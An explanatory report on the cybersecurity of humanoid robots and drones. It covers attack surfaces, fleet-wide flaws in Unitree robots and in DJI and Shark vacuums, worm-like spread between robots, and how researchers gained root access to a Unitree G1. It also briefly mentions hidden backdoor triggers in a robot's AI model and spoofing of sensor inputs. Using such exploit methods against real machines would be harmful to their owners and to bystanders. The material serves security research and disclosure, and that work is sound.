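# How the spread of humanoid robots and drones widens the attack surface of AI systems

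## What is an attack surface, and what does it include in a robot or a drone?

The attack surface of a computer system is every point where someone could feed it input, take data from it or change what it does. A laptop's attack surface includes its keyboard, its ports, its Wi-Fi connection and every web page its user opens. Humanoid robots and drones have most of those points, plus motion sensors, satellite receivers and motors. Researchers use the term embodied AI for AI that senses and acts on the physical world through such a machine. *Attack surface*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, includes points on the boundary of the system and of any component inside it. Component boundaries matter in a robot because it has many components and a false message can enter between any two.

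*Your Security Plan*, a guide from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), uses a house to introduce security planning. The attack surface of a house is every door, window and letterbox, and also the residents, since a caller might persuade one of them to open the door. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do what the householder meant to prevent, such as a back-door latch that fails to catch. An exploit is a working method of using that flaw, such as sliding a plastic card past the latch. A threat model states who might pose a threat, what access they have and what they want. EFF lists burglars, roommates and guests. A better latch would stop only the burglar, because the roommate has a key.

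CERT/CC is a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws. Its *Vulnerability* traces vulnerabilities to design and configuration decisions as well as programming mistakes, so a product can work exactly as its maker intended and still be vulnerable. A vulnerability can also go unused for years. IEEE's *Exploit* describes an exploit as the mechanism that turns a flaw into an attack.

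### One command through a humanoid

*Hacking Robots Before Skynet* (Cerrudo and Apa, 2017), a study for the security consultancy IOActive, uses the term "robot ecosystem" for the robot, its operating system and software, its phone app, the maker's internet services and the networks connecting them. When someone at home uses a phone to have a humanoid fetch a cup, the request involves all of these.

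The first part of the attack surface is the phone app. Anyone who controls the phone can send the robot orders that appear to come from its owner. Cerrudo and Apa noted that an attacker can also use a hacked robot to reach the owner's phone.

The app usually passes the request to a cloud account, which links the robot to its owner. Someone with the account's password could order a different task or read what the robot has recorded. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in embodied AI, traces how a false instruction in the cloud becomes a structured command and then a movement. It also describes how an outsider could use stolen sensor data to reconstruct the rooms the robot has seen. The cloud also delivers over-the-air updates, which are new software sent through a network, and a false update could replace all the software that handles the request after it leaves the cloud. Computer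 Weekly's *Why embodied AI security extends beyond the robot* (2026) lists credentials, cloud services and update channels as the likely targets.

Next, the request crosses a radio link. *Beyond Model Jailbreak* (2025) maps the entry points of the Go2, a robot dog from the Chinese maker Unitree. It lists Wi-Fi, a mobile connection, a live control channel and Bluetooth Low Energy (BLE), a short-range link often used to set up a robot from a phone. If the link is not encrypted, a person in range can read or alter the traffic. If the robot does not check who is sending commands, that person can send their own.

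The onboard computer receives the message. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports that the computer in Unitree's G1 humanoid runs Linux on an eight-core chip with 8 gigabytes of memory, and that a person who opens the casing can reach its debugging connectors. Root access, which is full control of a computer's operating system, lets an attacker change any program on it and can let them falsify what people see. *SoK* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025), a review of 89 studies bearing on humanoid security, cites an experiment in which researchers replaced the software on an industrial robot's handheld control panel so that the screen misled the operator about the robot's state.

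An AI model then determines how to fetch the cup. Some robots use a language-model planner, which turns a request into a list of actions. Others use a vision-language-action model (VLA), a single model that turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. An attacker can change the audio or camera images the model receives without altering the model itself. Tampering with the model is harder to notice. Surve and colleagues describe a test in which everyday objects triggered hidden behaviour in a robot arm that otherwise performed normally.

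The plan then passes through middleware, the software that carries messages between a robot's programs. ROS 2 is a common example. On the G1, the depth cameras, microphones, motion sensor and satellite receiver all publish their readings through middleware on the local network. Where the default settings let programs connect without proving their identity, an intruding program can pose as a sensor or the planner, or replay old readings as if they were current. Surve and colleagues cite an internet-wide scan that found more than 100 systems running ROS, the predecessor of ROS 2, that strangers could reach and command without a login.

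The motor controller converts the plan into electric current. *From bits to atoms* treats controllers as the boundary between software and motion, where small changes have large effects. Researchers who altered the control settings of an industrial arm made it inaccurate and unstable. At the joint, a magnetic field can bias the sensor that measures the angle. Joints also leak information. In another experiment in the same review, a smartphone's microphone picked up enough gearbox noise to reconstruct what a robot was doing.

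The safeguards that can catch an alteration depend on where along this path it occurs. The planner may refuse a harmful request from the phone, and a motion limit may stop a bad plan, but the planner cannot correct a joint sensor that reports the wrong angle. Surve and colleagues sort all of this into a seven-layer security model that runs from hardware up to speech and gesture.

### One command through a drone

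A drone's path is shorter, and more of it is wireless. It begins at the ground controller, which may be a handheld remote, a phone or a server that manages several aircraft. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (2025) counts the operator as part of the attack surface here, even for a fully autonomous drone, because a fraudulent message can trick whoever plans the flight into giving up a password. An intruder who crashes the ground software cuts off every drone it controls.

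A drone's radio link carries commands up to the aircraft and video and position reports down. An attacker can drown out the signal (jamming) or imitate it (spoofing). *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026) also lists a remote-identification transmitter among a small drone's usual parts, so the aircraft transmits information about itself by design.

A drone's flight controller keeps it stable and on its planned route. *Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles* (2025) describes the controller as a computer with its own operating system, middleware and application code. An attacker who gets into that software can change the route or the rules the controller uses to follow it.

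An attacker can mislead a drone's satellite positioning without breaking into the drone or changing its software. The receiver calculates its position from weak signals sent from space, and a stronger false signal can shift the result. The flight controller then corrects an error that does not exist and steers the aircraft off course. Motion sensors have a similar weakness. Surve and colleagues cite researchers who destabilised drones with sound at the resonant frequency of the gyroscope, the sensor that measures rotation.

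Motors and propellers are also part of the attack surface. In one experiment, attackers altered the design file of a drone's 3D-printed propeller. The propeller passed a visual inspection but broke in mid-flight and brought the drone down.

### Three ways to harm

Both walkthroughs assumed an intruder, but harm from robots and drones has three origins. An outsider may take control of the machine or deceive its sensors. An authorised user may use a working machine for a harmful purpose. For example, a man who flies his own drone past a neighbour's bedroom window exploits no vulnerability. Finally, the AI may make a harmful mistake even when nobody intends harm.

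When a robot ruins stock in a warehouse, the damage can look the same whether an attacker, faulty software or a wrong setting caused it. Yoav Levy, chief executive of the monitoring company Upstream, gives this example in *When A Hacked Robot Breaks Something, Which Policy Pays?* (Hinton, 2026). Who is liable and which insurance policy applies may depend on the cause. Levy has an interest in the question because he sells the monitoring that would tell these causes apart, but the point holds regardless. He leaves out the owner who causes the damage on purpose, which would be difficult to identify through monitoring because the logs would record a valid user giving valid commands.

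Robots can cause serious harm through error alone, without an attacker. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) gives the illustrative example of a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day, which amounts to 100 mistakes a day. Cerrudo and Apa collected real accidents that involved no attacker: a security robot knocked down a toddler in a Californian shopping centre, an industrial robot in Alabama restarted abruptly in 2015 and killed a woman, and a malfunctioning robot cannon killed nine soldiers and seriously injured 14 others in 2007. They inferred that someone controlling such machines remotely could cause similar events deliberately.

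The remedy also depends on the source of the problem. Encryption can keep a stranger off the radio link, but it doesn't stop the owner from misusing the machine. A more reliable model makes fewer mistakes, such as dropping cups, but it will also more reliably follow orders from someone using a stolen account.

### What a laptop does not have to cope with

Walls and a locked door are an office laptop's first protection against attack. Surve and colleagues call humanoids "perimeter-less assets" because they work in hospitals, factories and public venues, where a stranger can walk up, speak to the robot, hold something in front of its cameras or reach for a port.

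Most of the attack surface of a robot or drone seems to be reachable without touching the machine. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports on a database of publicly disclosed flaws in robots, drones and their AI software, which a group of hackers opened in December 2026. An attacker could exploit 897 of the 1,134 recorded flaws over a network or from nearby, and only eight required physical access to the hardware. These counts reflect where researchers have looked, and software is easier to examine than a robot's internal hardware. Only 255 of the records concern robots specifically. Even so, the gap is wide enough to suggest that a locked casing protects against very few attacks.

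Robots also have tighter deadlines than office networks. A walking robot stays up by repeatedly measuring its posture and correcting its joints, and Surve and colleagues put the usual deadline for one round of this at 1 to 10 milliseconds. They cite an experiment on a small research humanoid, the ROBOTIS OP3, whose balance loop runs 1,000 times a second. Competition for the processor, lasting only microseconds at a time, made the loop miss its deadlines, and the robot fell even though nobody had sent it a false command. An alarm that sounds two seconds after an intrusion is quick on an office network, but the OP3's loop should run 2,000 times in those two seconds, so the alarm would help only with the investigation. Security checks that run inside the loop use some of the few milliseconds available, so they can themselves cause falls.

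Finally, an error in a robot or drone can cause physical movement. A wrong joint angle swings an arm, whereas a wrong number in a spreadsheet stays on the screen until someone notices it. If the arm hits someone, restoring files from a backup won't undo the injury.

### The first robot-hacking studies

Cerrudo and Apa's 2017 study covered home, business and industrial robots from six companies, including SoftBank's humanoids NAO and Pepper and Universal Robots' factory arms. IOActive's 2026 retrospective, *From Skynet to AI Agents*, puts the number of robots at over a dozen. Cerrudo and Apa found nearly 50 vulnerabilities although they didn't have all the robots, because they could examine phone apps, operating systems and update files separately. They said their work fell well short of a full audit.

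Most of the flaws were ordinary. Robots accepted commands from anyone on the network, sent data unencrypted, installed software without checking where it came from, or shipped with default passwords that owners could not change. The two researchers blamed the industry's habit of building prototypes in laboratories with little protection, then selling them as products without adding more. Four of the six vendors answered IOActive's reports, and two promised fixes that never came.

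In March 2018, Cerrudo and Apa demonstrated what IOActive (2018) announced as the first ransomware attack on robots. Ransomware is malicious software that locks victims out until they pay. It normally blocks access to files, but robots store few files worth a ransom. IOActive's *Robots Want Bitcoins too* argued that attackers could instead demand payment for the robot's working time. The demonstration changed the robot's behavior and blocked the factory reset that might have reversed the change. Repair could then require sending the robot to its maker, as IOActive had to do when its own robot broke down during the research, and waiting a couple of weeks for its return. SoftBank had received a report of the underlying flaw in January 2017, but over a year later IOActive knew of no fix. About 20,000 of SoftBank's Pepper robots and 10,000 of its NAO robots were then in use.

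Gant News' *Ransomware experiment shows the dangers of hacking robots* (2018) reported that the attack worked only if the attacker was on the same Wi-Fi network as the robot. It also reported that IOActive had built the attack on a NAO and thought it would probably work on Pepper. IOActive now says it infected both.

Later that year, Giaretta, De Donno and Dragoni (2018) published *Adding Salt to Pepper*, which they believed to be the first structured security assessment of any humanoid. Automated scanners produced six warnings about Pepper, none rated above medium severity. The researchers found the serious problems by hand. Pepper's administration page sent the owner's login unencrypted, and the robot let them try 1,000 passwords in a minute without slowing them down. Worst, anyone who could reach its programming interface over the network could use the cameras, microphones and every moving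 part without a password. Giaretta and colleagues hesitated to call this a bug because the interface worked as SoftBank had designed it, but it is a vulnerability under CERT/CC's definition. Pepper did reject the forged certificates with which the team tried to intercept its encrypted traffic. The team had only two robots, both supplied to universities for research, and did not claim that every Pepper on sale shared the faults.

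These were all demonstrations, and as late as August 2025 Surve and colleagues knew of no major, publicly documented attack on a humanoid. The flaws have changed little. IOActive and the robot-security firm Alias Robotics examined a robot lawnmower, a powered exoskeleton and a window cleaner for a study published in March 2026, and none had the basic protections that Cerrudo and Apa had recommended nine years earlier. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reported two routes to root access on a current humanoid, one starting over Bluetooth.

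## How many machines are there, and how far can one flaw spread among them?

A flaw that gives someone root access to one humanoid generally works on every other robot that runs the same software. The damage it can do depends on how many of these robots exist, how many companies make them and how they connect to each other.

### Counting humanoids

Estimates of humanoid robot shipments in 2025 range from about 13,000 to about 18,600. The research firm Omdia gave the lowest estimate (TechNode, 2026). IDC, another research firm, expected about 18,000, up around 508% in a year, according to Jiemian's *IDC sees global humanoid robot shipments at about 18,000 units in 2025*. Analysts at the bank UBS gave the highest estimate, which Durden (2026) quoted in *UBS Identifies When Humanoid Robots Will Invade Factory Floors* on the financial site ZeroHedge.

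Most of the gap between Omdia's and UBS's totals comes from the smaller makers. Omdia counted 9,368 robots from the two largest makers, 5,168 from AgiBot and 4,200 from Unitree, while UBS put the same two companies at roughly 10,000. The other makers account for about 3,600 robots in Omdia's count and about 8,600 in UBS's.

Counts of a single company's robots differ too. Unitree's share prospectus put its 2025 shipments above 5,500, at least 1,300 more than Omdia's figure. Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026), which draws on the prospectus, says that coverage of the industry often lumps together orders, letters of intent, demonstration units and robots that customers have put to work. The definition of a humanoid may add to the confusion, since some Chinese makers are developing wheeled versions that one analyst might count and another leave out.

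The research firm Smart Analytics Global estimates that makers shipped about 19,100 humanoids in the first half of 2026, up 272% from a year earlier, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026). That is more than even UBS counted for all of 2025.

Production figures can differ from shipment figures, as they do for AgiBot. The company had built 15,000 humanoids by June 2026, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). The first 5,000 took more than two years and the next 10,000 took six months. Smart Analytics Global puts AgiBot's shipments at about 8,400 in the first half of 2026, so some of the new robots were probably in stock or kept by AgiBot.

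Tesla has given no production figure for its new Optimus line. On 22 July 2026 it told investors that it was still installing the line and would start production soon. Elon Musk had earlier predicted that thousands of Optimus robots would be working in Tesla's factories by the end of 2025. Other American companies have shipped robots, but not many. According to Unitree's prospectus, Figure AI and Agility Robotics each shipped about 150 in 2025. Unitree competes with both, but no other shipment data suggests that the true numbers are much larger.

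Forecasts for all of 2026 vary even more than the counts. UBS expected demand for 30,000 humanoids, and Smart Analytics Global expects shipments of nearly 60,000. AgiBot says it alone will ship 40,000 to 50,000. It shipped 8,400 in the first half, so it would have to ship almost four times as many in the second half to reach even 40,000.

### Who makes them and where they work

Chinese vendors supplied more than 97% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026. AgiBot had 44% of the world total and Unitree 31%, so about three-quarters of the new robots ran software from two companies. A year earlier, the six largest brands were all Chinese, according to Omdia data cited by Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026). Chinese customers account for over 85% of demand, according to TechRepublic, and new US import restrictions may keep that share high.

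Smart Analytics Global classed more than 70% of first-half shipments as industrial or commercial, up from about 50% a year earlier. Much of this use may still be experimental. Universities and research institutes bought 70% to 74% of the humanoids Unitree sold in 2025, and only about 9% went to what the company classed as real industrial use.

One of the best-documented factory jobs is at BMW's plant in South Carolina, where a Figure AI humanoid moved more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts over eleven months. Figure AI reported these numbers itself, though BMW has not disputed them. In June 2026, eight AgiBot robots loaded and unloaded a tablet production line in Nanchang around the clock for six days. Google DeepMind's trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines followed in November. These are small groups of robots under close supervision, but factories put many identical machines in one building,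 which makes it easier for a flaw to spread among them by radio.

Humanoids remain rare in homes, and Smart Analytics Global does not expect a mass market for household models within five years. Most household robots are vacuum cleaners, which also have cameras, wheels and cloud accounts. Humanoids may not match their numbers for a long time. The largest fleet-wide flaws of 2026 were in vacuums.

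### Counting drones

The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) *Drones by the Numbers* (2025) listed 837,513 registrations in November 2025. The total includes 453,635 commercial drones and 371,334 recreational flyers, who register themselves and may each own several drones. The other 12,544 are paper registrations, which DroneXL (2026) says are typically for drones above 55 pounds.

There are probably more drones in the US than the FAA register suggests, because hobbyists do not have to register those under 0.55 pounds. However, some registered drones must have crashed or stopped flying.

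Growth in the commercial fleet may have slowed. About 126,000 commercial operators registered new equipment in 2025, down from 135,000 in 2024, according to Unmanned Airspace's *FAA reports lower drone commercial registrations but stronger forecast growth*. The FAA thinks new registrations have peaked. But its automated system processed 688,716 requests to fly in controlled airspace between January and November 2025, 9.2% more than in the same months of 2024.

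Military production is much larger. In July 2026, President Zelensky said Ukraine was producing 10 million drones a year and set a target of 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). Most of these appear to be small first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers through the aircraft's camera. A November estimate in RBC-Ukraine's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів* puts FPV production at 8 to 9 million for the year. Ukraine made an average of 300 long-range drones a day in August and planned to reach 1,000, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026). The August rate would yield about 110,000 a year, roughly 1% of Zelensky's figure.

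Good figures for Russia are harder to find. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said in January 2026 that Russia planned to make 1,000 drones a day (Lytvyn, 2026, *РФ планує випускати 1000 безпілотників на добу*). That would be 365,000 a year, but it is an opponent's account of a plan. Comparing it with Ukraine's 10 million would also be misleading if the Russian figure leaves out small FPV drones.

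Headlines can also misstate figures. *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) describes a ministry statement about purchases by its procurement agency. Deliveries had risen to almost 3.7 times the previous year's level, an increase of about 270%, and contracts to 5.5 times. Neither number measures production. Production doesn't measure fleet size either, because many military drones fly once and explode.

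### Why a shared flaw is worse than many separate ones

Suppose a company runs 10,000 robots, and each has a 1% chance of being compromised in a given year. If the flaws are independent, so that breaking into one robot doesn't help an attacker break into another, the company should expect 10,000 × 0.01 = 100 compromised robots a year. The standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) is the square root of 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 10. In roughly 95 years out of 100, the number will fall between 80 and 120. The company can plan for that with spare robots and a repair team.

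Now suppose that all 10,000 robots share one flaw, and that each year there is a 1% chance that someone finds it and uses it on the whole fleet. The average loss is still 100 robots a year, but on average the company loses none in 99 years out of 100 and all 10,000 in the other. The standard deviation is now about 995. No practical stock of spares would cover the bad year, and a manager who looked only at the average, or at the company's record so far, would see no reason to worry.

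Real fleets fall between these two cases, because robots differ in their settings and software versions. Even a weak link between them matters a great deal. For *n* robots with a risk *p* each and a correlation *ρ* between any two, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) is

*n* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × [1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*].

With a correlation of 0.01, learning that one robot is compromised raises the chance for any other robot from 1% to about 2%. Across 10,000 robots, even this small correlation raises the standard deviation of the number compromised from 10 to 100.

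The 1% is only an illustration, and it should probably differ between the two cases. An attacker has more reason to spend months on a flaw that gives access to 10,000 robots than on one that gives access to a single robot. But a popular design also attracts people who report flaws. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of Alias Robotics, explained in IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) that researchers concentrate on Unitree mainly because its robots are available and affordable. When robots share a design, one update can also fix them all.

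Buying from several makers would limit the damage from one flaw but make incidents more frequent. If ten makers each supplied 1,000 of the robots, and each maker's software had its own 1% annual risk, the average loss would again be 100 robots a year. The chance of at least one incident in a year would rise from 1% to almost 10%, but a typical incident would disable 1,000 robots instead of 10,000. Someone who fears a total shutdown should accept that trade, but a small firm that can't afford to maintain ten kinds of robot might reasonably refuse it.

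Different models from the same maker offer much less protection. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, all Unitree models use firmware (a device's built-in software) derived from one codebase. The flaw it describes, part of the UniPwn research, affects the Go2 and B2 robot dogs as well as the G1 and H1 humanoids. A factory that used a Unitree humanoid to carry parts and a Unitree dog to patrol the fence would have the same flaw in both. Buying a more expensive version of the Go1, an earlier Unitree dog, did not help either. CyberInsider reported that the $2,500, $3,500 and $8,500 versions all had the same software architecture and the same hidden remote-access service.

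A flaw common to every AgiBot humanoid would affect 44% of the robots shipped in the first half of 2026, and one common to every Unitree humanoid would affect 31%. These are upper limits, since not every robot runs the same version. Recorded Future's *Hacking Embodied AI* (2026) warns that a company may have to withdraw its full fleet while it investigates, including robots that no attacker has touched. Recorded Future sells threat intelligence, so it gains from such warnings, but this one follows from the robots' shared design, because the company has little reason to trust any of them until it knows which are affected.

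### Three flaws that reached whole fleets

The calculation treats a fleet-wide compromise as a single event. Three recent cases show how that can happen. In each, the weak point was a remote service connected to every machine.

Unitree's Go1 robot dog contained a service called CloudSail, which its owners had not asked for and its documentation did not mention. The service started with the robot and opened a tunnel, a private connection that let someone elsewhere reach the robot even behind a home or office firewall. Anyone with a valid management key could use it. AHA!'s *CVE-2025-2894* (2025), the advisory that disclosed the flaw, warned that a key holder could control the dog completely and use it to enter the network it was on.

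The security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre, who found the service, obtained a working key. Makris told Axios (*Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product*, 2025) that they could not tell whether Unitree had built a backdoor on purpose or had been careless. Unitree replied that hackers had obtained the key illegally, that it had shut the service down and that newer models were unaffected. It also said such services were common in robots. Even so, someone else had held a key to the robot through a service the owner didn't know existed.

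The second case began in early 2026, when a software engineer, Sammy Azdoufal, wanted to steer his DJI Romo robot vacuum with a PlayStation controller. He used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers, then connected to them with the token (a digital pass) that proved he owned it. Lichtenberg (2026) reported that the servers accepted him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. He could see through their cameras, listen through their microphones and draw floor plans of the homes they cleaned.

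DJI's servers checked that Azdoufal was a genuine customer but did not check which vacuums were his, so he did not have to break any encryption. DJI said in its defence that it had always encrypted the traffic, but DroneXL (2026) notes that the encryption protected data on its way to the server, and Azdoufal was reading it at the other end. Some of DJI's portable power stations used the same servers and also appeared in his results, so the mistake affected more than one type of product.

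The third case, which became public in July 2026, was similar but larger. SharkNinja sends commands to its Shark robot vacuums through Amazon's cloud, and each vacuum proves its identity to the cloud with a digital certificate. A researcher known as tokay0 took his own vacuum apart, extracted its certificate and found that it was also valid for other people's vacuums. Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* (2026) compares the system to private inboxes in which every vacuum could post commands to all the others. An attacker needed physical access to only one vacuum, which could be bought in a shop, to run commands with root access on others from anywhere.

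Amazon's cloud regions did limit how far the flaw in the vacuum cleaners could spread. Amazon divides its cloud into 39 separate regions, and a certificate from one region did not work in another. Amazon presumably did not design the regions for this purpose, but a maker could deliberately divide its fleet into groups so that no single credential works in more than one.

Because all three flaws depended on central services, the companies could fix them without waiting for owners to act, but they did so at different speeds. Unitree cancelled the known key within two days of the 2025 report, although Makris and Finisterre had publicly raised their suspicions in December 2023. DJI says it found the Romo flaw itself in late January 2026. It issued patches on 8 and 10 February, but the first did not reach all its servers, and a separate flaw was still open a week later. DJI later described the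 Romo repair as complete in *Security and Continuous Improvement*.

SharkNinja took about 20 weeks to fix the flaw. Tokay0 reported it on 1 March and recorded the fix on 20 July, a few days after publishing his method. According to Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands*, the company had promised a fix by 10 July and missed that date. The fix required a change to SharkNinja's cloud settings but no new software on the vacuums, so the size of the fleet is unlikely to explain the delay.

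### Seen on a network or hacked?

Reports of these flaws included large numbers that are easy to mistake for counts of hacked machines. The table lists what the researchers saw separately from what they did.

| Case | Machines seen | What the researchers did |
|---|---|---|
| Shark vacuums (Tom's Hardware) | 1,517,605 serial numbers in one region in 24 hours, of which 673,816 replied to a probe | Took control of vacuums that tokay0 had bought |
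| Go1 robot dogs (SecurityWeek's *Hackers Could Unleash Chaos Through Backdoor in China-Made Robot Dogs*; Axios) | 1,919 that had connected at some point, of which two were still active | Tested the flaw on each other's robots |
| DJI Romo vacuums (DroneXL) | About 7,000 | Received live data from other people's vacuums, including a journalist's review unit |

The Shark numbers are the easiest to misread. A serial number shows that a vacuum exists and was online, and a reply to the probe suggests that it had the feature that carried out remote commands. Neither proves that an attack would have worked, and tokay0 wrote that the number of affected devices was difficult to estimate. The count could also be too low, because it covered one region for one day and missed vacuums that were switched off. The one-day count was still about 40 times the number of humanoids shipped in 2025 and the first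 half of 2026 combined.

An attacker with the Go1 key in March 2025 could have reached only the two robot dogs then online, but someone who had it earlier could have reached more. The list of past connections included machines at MIT, Princeton and Carnegie Mellon, but it does not show whether anyone had entered those networks.

The Romo case came closest to a mass intrusion, since the servers actually sent Azdoufal other people's data. DJI says the activity it detected was mainly researchers' testing and that it found no evidence of misuse. But DJI was judging its own servers, and few outsiders could check its account. Modern Robotics & A.I. found no public evidence that criminals had used the Shark flaw.

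Criminals and pranksters do hijack home robots, however. Recorded Future cites an incident in which a remote hacker made Ecovacs vacuums in real households shout obscenities and racial slurs. The incident was much smaller than readers might expect from the Shark count.

### Spread from robot to robot

A flaw in a central server can expose a whole fleet at once. A flaw in a robot's radio link has a shorter reach, but it may be wormable, meaning that each infected robot can infect others without human help. Makris and Finisterre described UniPwn as wormable, saying that an infected Unitree robot could search for others within Bluetooth range and take them over.

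Whether such an infection grows or dies out depends on *R*, the average number of robots that each infected robot goes on to infect. Epidemiologists use the same quantity for diseases. A simple version is

*R* = robots met × share unpatched × success rate.

"Robots met" is the number of robots of the vulnerable design that come within radio range of an infected one before someone cleans it or switches it off. Suppose an infected robot meets eight others, 60% of them lack the patch, and half of the attempts on unpatched robots succeed. Then *R* = 8 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 2.4. On average, one infected robot infects 2.4 others, which infect about 6 more, which in turn infect about 14. After five rounds the total is around 136.

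If each of the eight meetings separately has a 30% chance of passing on the infection, an outbreak that begins with one robot still has about a 7% chance of dying out by itself. Growth also slows once infected robots mostly meet others that are already infected. In a hall with 20 robots, the worm runs out of targets long before the fifth round.

When *R* is below 1, each round is smaller than the last and the outbreak ends. In this example, *R* falls below 1 when fewer than 25% of the robots are unpatched, because 8 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 1. The fleet's owner can therefore stop an epidemic without patching every robot, but leaving the unpatched share just below 25% is risky. With 20% unpatched, *R* is 0.8 and an outbreak infects five robots on average, including the first. With 24% unpatched, *R* is 0.96 and the average is 25.

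More robots in the same space make the threshold harder to reach. If each infected robot meets 16 others instead of eight, the unpatched share must fall below 12.5%. A family with one humanoid and no robot-owning neighbours faces almost no risk from this kind of spread, however many robots are sold worldwide. The risk is much higher in a warehouse with 100 robots from one maker, and makers hope to sell most of their humanoids to factories and warehouses. In a fictional scenario from Recorded Future, a munitions plant buys 100 identical humanoids, and a command sent to one by Bluetooth passes to every robot within ten metres.

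Patching also works only if a patch exists. In December 2026, hackers opened a database of robot flaws. Modern Robotics & A.I. reported that only 127 of its 255 robot-specific records (about 50%) had confirmed evidence of a fix, compared with 90% for AI software. Some of the other robot flaws may have fixes that nobody has confirmed. Where no fix exists, the unpatched share is 100%, and the owner can lower *R* only by reducing contact, for example by switching Bluetooth off, as Mayoral-Vilches advises Unitree's customers to do.

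The success rate is the least certain of the three numbers. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) describes Olivier Laflamme's UniBLEed research on the Unitree G1, which found that a compromised robot could attack others nearby. Laflamme tried this on only two robots in one room. His test shows that spread is possible, but it gives almost no idea how often an attempt would succeed on a factory floor full of metal, moving machines and competing radio signals.

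The published cases of robot-to-robot infection are researchers' demonstrations, not outbreaks among customers' machines. In May 2026, Recorded Future described a major physical incident involving hacked robots as still to come and almost certain within the next decade.

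## How have researchers taken over a commercial humanoid?

Most of the published work on taking over humanoids concerns one robot, the Unitree G1, which weighs about 90 pounds. Humanoid Guide's *Unitree exhibits G1 at IFA amid unresolved security questions* gives its base price as about $13,500, so even a small research team can buy one and take it apart. Researchers published four sets of findings on the G1 between September 2025 and August 2026.

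### UniPwn: a takeover through the Wi-Fi settings

A G1 owner can connect a new robot to Wi-Fi by sending it the network's name and password from a phone over Bluetooth Low Energy (BLE). In September 2025, Makris and Finisterre showed that a stranger within Bluetooth range could use the same setup service to get root access to the robot. Their method, UniPwn, relied on three mistakes.

The phone and the robot encrypt the setup messages, but every robot uses the same key. Anyone who extracts the key from one robot can read and write setup messages for all of them. Makris had posted the key on X in July, so by September an attacker no longer needed a robot to get it.

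The robot also checks whether the sender is an authorised user. According to the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society, a sender passes by encrypting one fixed word with the shared key. Anyone who has the key can therefore pass, so the check adds no protection beyond the encryption.

The last mistake was that Unitree's setup program copied the network name and password, unfiltered, into a command that the operating system ran with root access. An attacker could put instructions where the name belonged, and the robot would run them. NIST classes the flaw as command injection, the general term for getting a program to run data as commands.

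Fixing any one of these mistakes would have limited the attack, though not equally. With a separate key for each robot, taking one apart would not have given attackers the key to any other. Properly checking ownership would have stopped strangers who had the key. Filtering alone would have denied attackers root access, but they could still have moved the robot onto their own Wi-Fi network.

The demonstration Makris and Finisterre published only restarts the robot. Makris said an attacker could instead plant a program that runs at every start, sends out data and stops the owner from installing new firmware. The owner then could not use an update to remove the program. He was also worried about the Nottinghamshire police in Britain, who had begun testing a Go2 robot dog with the same flaw. He said the researchers had tried to warn the force before publishing and that it ignored them.

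Hackaday's *Unitree humanoid robot exploit looks like a bad one* (2025) describes UniPwn as one of the first public exploits to work across a robot maker's entire product line. The IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's broader claim, that UniPwn was the first major public exploit of a commercial humanoid, is harder to defend because Cerrudo and Apa had demonstrated ransomware on SoftBank's humanoids seven years earlier.

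Makris and Finisterre contacted Unitree about the flaws in May 2025. The company stopped replying in July, and the researchers published their findings on 20 September, while the flaws were still in current firmware. Publication gave attackers a working method before owners had a fix. It also prompted a public answer from Unitree within nine days, after four months of private messages had not.

### What Alias Robotics found inside a G1

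Alias Robotics, which sells robot security, published its own examination of the G1 in the same week. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) describes how the company opened the robot's chest, copied its complete file system and watched its network traffic. The paper's technical findings are specific enough for others to check, but its broader conclusions need more caution because the company gains when buyers worry about robots.

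The G1 protects its configuration files with two layers of encryption. Alias broke the outer layer completely and found the same key on several G1s, so dismantling one robot is enough to break that layer on the others. The inner layer scrambles the files with a sequence of numbers that depends on a starting value. A computer could try all of the roughly 4.3 billion possible values, but the team did not finish working out how the robot chooses one.

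Even so, *Cybersecurity AI*, the shorter paper by Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, rates the G1's security as the most mature its authors had seen in a commercial robot. Its comparison table shows that the typical robot does not encrypt its configuration. The table also lists the G1 as having no hardcoded secrets, which contradicts the paper's findings about shared keys. The high rating probably reflects how little protection other robots have.

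The most disputed finding concerns telemetry, the data that a machine sends its maker about its condition. The G1 connected to two outside servers within five seconds of starting and sent a report every 300 seconds. Alias read the contents during a ten-minute session, long enough for only two or three reports. The reports contained battery readings, the robot's orientation, the torque and temperature of every joint, a list of active services and figures on the computer's workload, but no sound or pictures.

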